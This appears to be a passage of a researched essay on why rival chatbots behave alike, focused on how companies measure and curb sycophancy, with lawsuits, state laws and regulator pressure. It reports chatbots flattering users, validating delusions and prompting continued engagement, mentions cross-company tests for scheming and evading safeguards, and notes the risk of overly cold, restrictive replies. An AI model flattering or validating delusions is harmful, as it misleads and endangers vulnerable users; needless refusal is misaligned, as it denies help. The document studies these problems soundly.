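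An AI judge can pass on a preference without supplying any text to copy. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against written criteria. Suppose the criteria cover only whether advice about the café is useful, but the judge scores answers 0.2 higher if they begin with some sympathy. The model being trained will learn to begin that way. Detailed criteria leave the judge less room for such preferences. Companies that used the same judge would all be subject to the same bias, much as they are all ranked by the same voters on a leaderboard.

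### Published methods and people who move

Companies also publish much of what a rival would need to copy their models' behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic have released their behaviour documents for anyone to reuse without permission. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since 2024, and xAI began publishing Grok's in 2025. A rival could copy a paragraph about flattery from any of these texts, but it would affect the rival's model only to the extent that training or prompting got the model to follow it.

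*Open Character Training* (2025), by Sharan Maiya and colleagues, supplied a method for doing this. Anthropic had described its character training in 2024 without releasing the code. Maiya's team, which included Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, published a full recipe and tried it on three open models with 11 personas, including a humorous one, a caring one and a malevolent one. The main steps are as follows:

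1. The developer writes a short list of statements describing the character.
2. A stronger model answers questions while playing that character.
3. The smaller model learns to prefer those answers to its own usual ones.
4. The smaller model then writes reflections on its character and conversations with itself, and trains on those too.

The resulting personas held up better than ones set by a system prompt when users told the model to abandon them. The method makes it cheaper for a small company to copy a rival's character, but creating an unusual one costs no more. Krishna and colleagues later used its trait test, with the same list of 144 traits, to compare rival models.

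In its December 2024 report on V3, DeepSeek said it had used constitutional AI, a method that its rival Anthropic had introduced two years earlier. In this method, a model judges answers against written principles. DeepSeek could have used it with quite different principles from Anthropic's.

Staff who change companies take undocumented knowledge with them. Mustafa Suleyman's start-up Inflection released Pi, a gentle and supportive chatbot, in May 2023. Microsoft hired him and most of his staff in March 2024, and that October it relaunched Copilot with a warmer manner that reviewers compared to Pi's. This is probably the clearest case of designers bringing a chatbot's personality to another company, though Microsoft may have hired them because it already wanted a warmer product.

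### Who introduced which feature

It is easier to tell when a company added a feature than when its chatbot's personality changed, so the table tracks features. Each date is the month in which a company first offered the feature to any of its users, even if only in a test or a paid plan. The numbers in brackets are how many months later that was than the first company's date.

| Feature | First | Later |
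|---|---|---|
| Memory across conversations, general assistants | OpenAI, February 2024 | Google, November 2024 (9); Meta, January 2025 (11); Microsoft and xAI, April 2025 (14); Anthropic, September 2025 (19) |
| Choice of style or personality, general assistants | Microsoft, March 2023 | xAI, December 2023 (9); Anthropic, November 2024 (20); OpenAI, August 2025 (29) |
| Companion characters | Replika, November 2017 | Character.AI, September 2022 (58); Meta, September 2023 (70); xAI, July 2025 (92) |
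| Adult chat, general assistants | xAI, February 2025 | OpenAI announced it in October 2025 (8) but shelved it |

No company was first with every feature. OpenAI was first with memory but the last of the four to offer a choice of personality, while xAI followed on three features and was first with one. Memory spread fastest, perhaps because it helps almost every user and carries less risk to a company's reputation than erotica.

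Releasing a feature after a rival doesn't prove that a company copied it. Companies work on features for months in private, and remembering a user's name is an obvious idea that became easier for everyone to build once models could handle longer inputs. A company that offers to import a rival's saved memories has studied the rival's product, but it may have planned its own memory feature long before. Copying features that tailor an assistant to its user can also make chatbots less alike in practice.

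### Imitation or a common cause

Chatbots could behave alike even if no company examined a rival's product. Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, for example, all restricted what teenagers could do with their chatbots within a year. All three faced lawsuits or pressure from regulators over harm to young users, which is enough to explain why they made similar changes.

Imitation should leave a more lopsided pattern. If company A copied model B, A's next model should resemble B more than other companies' models do:

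excess similarity = similarity of A to B − average similarity of other rivals to B

Suppose company A's new model scores 0.85 for similarity to the latest Claude, while other companies' new models average 0.73. The excess of 0.12 suggests that A did something the others didn't. If all the new models score 0.80, the excess is zero, and a shared cause is more likely.

Lee and colleagues' data allow a rough version of this test. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how closely various models' answers matched those of the August 2024 version of GPT‑4o in style, logic and content.

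| Model | Similarity to GPT‑4o |
|---|---|
| Average of Llama 3.1, Doubao, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek‑V3 | 4.10 |
| Qwen‑Max | 4.17 |
| GPT‑4o's own May 2024 version | 4.24 |

Qwen‑Max was almost as close to GPT‑4o as an earlier version of GPT‑4o was, with an excess of 0.43. This fits Alibaba's account of training smaller Qwen models on GPT‑4o's output. But the two companies may also have trained on similar web text or aimed at the same tests. The score also doesn't measure tone separately.

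The trait rankings of early 2026 suggest that distillation doesn't explain why some models have similar personalities. Krishna and colleagues found the greatest similarity between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT‑5.1, but the US agencies accuse neither Anthropic nor OpenAI of distilling the other's models. They do accuse Alibaba of distillation, yet its Qwen3 was in the least similar pair. The rankings cover a broad set of traits at one moment, so they can't rule out that Alibaba copied some narrower habit.

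The researchers who measured similarity haven't settled its cause. According to The Decoder, Liwei Jiang's team suggested that shared data, synthetic text and similar training methods might explain the repeated metaphors and phrases it found, but said causal analysis was still needed. Krishna and colleagues call the likeness "overdetermined", meaning there are more than enough causes to explain it. They list similar web text, overlapping pools of raters and similar safety limits, but they didn't test any of these separately.

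Timing would help to separate the explanations. If a company loses access to a rival's model, its excess similarity to that rival should shrink in later versions, while the effects of shared voters and laws should continue. Arbitrary habits would also help, because user demand could explain clear headings but is unlikely to explain the same phrase appearing in a third of all answers. Krishna and colleagues have published replies from both GPT‑4o and a version of Kimi K2, so researchers could check whether Kimi shares more of GPT‑4o's habits than the other models do. It should if the agencies are right about its training and GPT‑4o's manner survived in Kimi.

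## What pushes companies away from flattery

The lawsuits, laws and bad publicity that chatbot makers face mostly discourage flattery, as do business customers who check an assistant's work. But making a model less sycophantic can also leave users less satisfied, as OpenAI acknowledged when it launched GPT‑5, and these pressures have to outweigh that drawback.

### What companies measure

OpenAI released the flattering GPT‑4o update of April 2025 without testing it for sycophancy, but it had a test by August. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), staff scored replies to conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, and used the scores as a reward signal in training GPT‑5. OpenAI announced that sycophantic replies to messages designed to provoke flattery fell from 14.5% to under 6%. The system card gives scores of 0.145 for GPT‑4o and 0.052 for GPT‑5's main model, but describes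 them as reflecting the level of sycophancy, so they may be average severity ratings and not the share of replies that were sycophantic.

A model trained on a score will usually do better on that score, so figures from real use are more convincing. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with the latest GPT‑4o. It fell 64% on the test messages, so the training seems to have carried over to real conversations. However, OpenAI published only the relative falls, so a 69% drop could mean from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%.

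Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, drawn from a sample of a million from March and April 2026. A Claude model judged whether the assistant had been willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoken frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships accounted for 12% of the requests and about a third of the sycophantic conversations.

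In conversations about relationships, Claude usually heard only one side of a quarrel, and users pushed back more often than they did on other subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic 18% of the time when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic wrote artificial conversations with this kind of pressure and trained its next models on them. It then tested the new models on real conversations in which an older Claude had already flattered the user. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed, because many other things changed between the two models.

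xAI's figures show how much a result depends on the test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes three tests of how readily the model goes along with a user. In the first, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. The second works like having the café owner and her sceptical brother submit the same accounts. It adds opposite beliefs to the same question, such as whether aliens are real, and checks whether the answer changes. The third presents a user who has delusions.

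| Model | What the number counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5, main model | Level of sycophancy on provoking messages | 0.052 |
| Claude, spring 2026 | Guidance conversations with any sycophancy | 9% |
| Grok 4.20 | Factual answers that change after a wrong hint | 4% |
| Grok 4.20 | Pairs of answers that differ with the user's belief | 35% |
| Grok 4.20 | Scenarios in which it validates a delusion | 2% |
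| Grok 4.5 | Average loss of accuracy after a wrong hint | 0.01% |

Nobody can rank the three companies from this table, since one Grok model scores anywhere from 2% to 35%. The choice of messages alone can change a rate tenfold. If t is the share of test messages that invite flattery, a is how often the assistant flatters on those, and b is how often it flatters on the rest, then

measured rate = t × a + (1 − t) × b

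Suppose an assistant flatters 20% of users who are fishing for praise and 1% of everyone else. A test made up entirely of people fishing for praise would show a flattery rate of 20%, while a random sample of conversations in which 5% of users are fishing for praise would show about 2%. The companies also count different things and use different models as judges.

Even one company's figures may not be comparable over time. xAI's older figure, 4%, counts every answer that changes. The 0.01% in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* is a net loss of accuracy, so changes from wrong to right cancel changes from right to wrong. The drop could therefore come partly from the new formula. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 0.04%, which is still only a few answers in 10,000.

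Between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, the wrong-hint result improved from 7% to 4%, but the opposite-beliefs result barely changed, from 36% to 35%. The Grok 4.5 card replaced the second test with a similar one for biased framing, on which the model scored 20.4%. The Grok 4.6 card includes neither. A wrong-hint test may suit a model that xAI sold mainly for coding and office work, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Grok 4.5. It would not catch flattery about the soup café plan, which has no single correct answer.

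Companies also choose what to publish and when. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and Fortune (2025) reported that an Anthropic researcher called this "reckless". xAI published one in August. Publishing is still useful because it gives outsiders evidence they can use to criticize a company. For example, reporters learned from one of xAI's own reports that sycophancy had roughly tripled in Grok 4.1.

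### Tests by rivals and outsiders

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Only Anthropic tested for sycophancy, and it found some in every model from both companies except OpenAI's o3, which was also the most robust model overall, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The finding is more credible because it is unflattering to Anthropic's own models as well as OpenAI's.

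OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude prioritized instructions correctly, resisted attempts to get round its safeguards, invented facts, or schemed. It warned against exact comparisons, partly because some of the test conversations targeted weaknesses in particular OpenAI models, and Claude might have different ones. A sycophancy test built from one company's worst conversations would have the same fault.

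Independent researchers can give every model the same test. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) gave five models the same increasingly delusional conversation, cut off at three points, and had people rate the replies. GPT‑4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave risky replies, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT‑5.2 Instant mostly gave safe ones. As the conversation grew longer, the risky models' replies tended to get worse, while the safe models intervened more firmly.

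That is good evidence that OpenAI changed its models after GPT‑4o. It also shows the limits of a company's own numbers. In xAI's audit, Grok 4.1 validated delusions in only 8% of scenarios, yet its Fast version was among the risky models here. The two versions may differ, and the audit may also have been easier.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a large simulation that covers a wider range of conduct. It has 809 measures, each with six scenarios, half of them involving teenagers. The ten models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of cases but avoided the undesired behaviour in only 53.1%, and they differed most in avoiding undesired behaviour. In emotional conversations, they avoided inviting the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time.

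The simulated users deliberately pressured the models, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. Some of the invitations may also have been harmless politeness. But similar invitations appear even in replies meant to discourage dependence. In October 2025, OpenAI published an example of how ChatGPT should answer someone who prefers it to people. The reply recommended human company, then asked what made talking to ChatGPT easier or better. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* pointed out that this invites the user to keep talking and compliment the chatbot.

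Experts also disagree about what a good reply is. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with that update, and those who judged the chatbot's replies to people in distress disagreed up to 29% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. A company can train away gushing praise without settling such disagreements, but it can't fully specify how supportive a chatbot should be.

### Lawsuits over deaths

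In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and those of several other families. The settlements ended these cases before a jury decided whether a chatbot's manner can make it defective.

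The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They later added a claim that the company had shortened safety testing and weakened its safeguards against self-harm to increase engagement, Platformer reported. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. That month, plaintiffs in seven more suits, four of them over suicides, accused the company of releasing GPT‑4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

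These claims make a company's commercial motive part of the case against it. A jury could read even a seemingly routine memo setting a target for daily users as evidence that staff knew why the chatbot was so agreeable. Many people are also at risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million people, or 0.15% of weekly users, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

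Legal pressure has already changed products. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors while it faced such suits, and OpenAI retrained ChatGPT to handle distress better. But legal pressure has much less effect on everyday flattery. If the café owner lost her savings and sued, she would have to show that the chatbot's praise caused her to open the café and that a reasonable person would have relied on it, and few lawyers would take the case. Lawsuits therefore push companies to prevent rare disasters, especially those involving children, far more than to correct millions of slightly generous opinions.

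### Laws and regulators

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was among the first state laws on companion chatbots. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which could include a general assistant with memory. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An early draft would have required companies to prevent chatbots from using unpredictable rewards to encourage more use, but legislators removed that requirement, and the final law does not mention flattery.

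| Measure | What it asks of a chatbot or its maker |
|---|---|
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Respond to signs of suicidal thoughts with a referral for help; tell users at the start, and every three hours of continued use, that they are not talking to a person |
| California's SB 243 | Disclose that it is AI if users could be misled; follow a published protocol on suicide; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; keep sexual material from them |
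| Washington State's HB 2225, from January 2027 | For minors, avoid manipulative ways of prolonging a relationship, such as guilt and excessive praise |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, September 2025 | No change in behaviour; seven companies must explain how they test companion chatbots and earn money from engagement |
| Letter from 42 attorneys general, December 2025 | Test for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release; allow independent audits; warn users who were exposed to them |

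Washington's law comes closest to regulating flattery, but it covers only praise directed at minors that is meant to create attachment or prolong use. Proving that intent may require internal messages like those reporters obtained from OpenAI. A break reminder is much easier to check, but it doesn't change the rest of the conversation.

The attorneys general addressed sycophancy directly, and for users of all ages, in a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They also asked the companies to keep decisions about revenue separate from decisions about safety. The letter is not binding, but they warned that sycophantic outputs might already break state laws, and they can bring cases under those laws. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry also puts indirect pressure on companies, since their answers can lead to an investigation.

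### Public ridicule

Public ridicule pushed OpenAI away from flattery faster than any court or regulator did. After ChatGPT's April 2025 update, a Reddit user told the chatbot about a plan to sell "shit on a stick", and it called the idea genius. Willison wrote in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”* that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem. Within days, OpenAI added an instruction to ChatGPT's system prompt to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

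The joke spread because anyone could see that the praise was absurd. OpenAI went back to a version that Altman also considered too flattering but that had drawn far less mockery. Ridicule therefore removed the most obvious flattery and left a milder form in place. Grok 4.1 also drew some mockery in the press, but xAI did not report a lower rate for a new model until the following April.

Subtle flattery is hard to ridicule. A calm, well-organised plan for the soup café that leaves out the summer rent looks like good advice in a screenshot. Cheng and colleagues found that people often think a sycophantic chatbot is objective. They also found that the chatbot's tone matters little. A company that feared only ridicule could remove the word "brilliant" from its chatbot's replies, let it keep agreeing with users, and lose few of those who came for the agreement.

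Tests can reveal flattery that readers miss, but only if they include the situations where it occurs. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for sycophancy and encouraging delusions in automated audits. Yet when it had Opus 4.5 continue real conversations that had already gone wrong, the model corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time.

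### Restraint as a shared personality

These shared pressures can also make rival assistants more alike. xAI measured Grok 4.20's sycophancy with a test that Anthropic's researchers had published, and built its audit tool on Petri, which Anthropic also released. If xAI judges success by that test, Anthropic's idea of sycophancy will influence which version of Grok xAI releases.

Laws have a more direct effect. Two companion apps with very different characters must both interrupt teenagers in California every three hours and have a protocol for suicidal users. Companies can also end up with similar replies because they fear similar harm. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to encourage human relationships when a user prefers talking to it over talking to people, and Claude's constitution includes much the same guidance.

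These pressures all push chatbots towards restraint, with less praise, fewer appeals to keep talking and more referrals to other people. This can go too far. A test that counts every agreement as sycophancy would reward an assistant for disagreeing with users who are right, and a lawyer worried about one terrible conversation may prefer a cold reply to a kind one. Users who missed GPT‑4o were partly complaining about this kind of change.

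The convergence is incomplete so far. GPT‑5.2 joined Claude among the safer models in the test with the delusional conversation, but Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast did not, although their makers faced many of the same pressures. The strictest rules on how chatbots talk to users protect only minors. A company can comply with them by building a separate mode for teenagers, as OpenAI has done, so competing companies' teen modes may become similar well before their chatbots for adults do.
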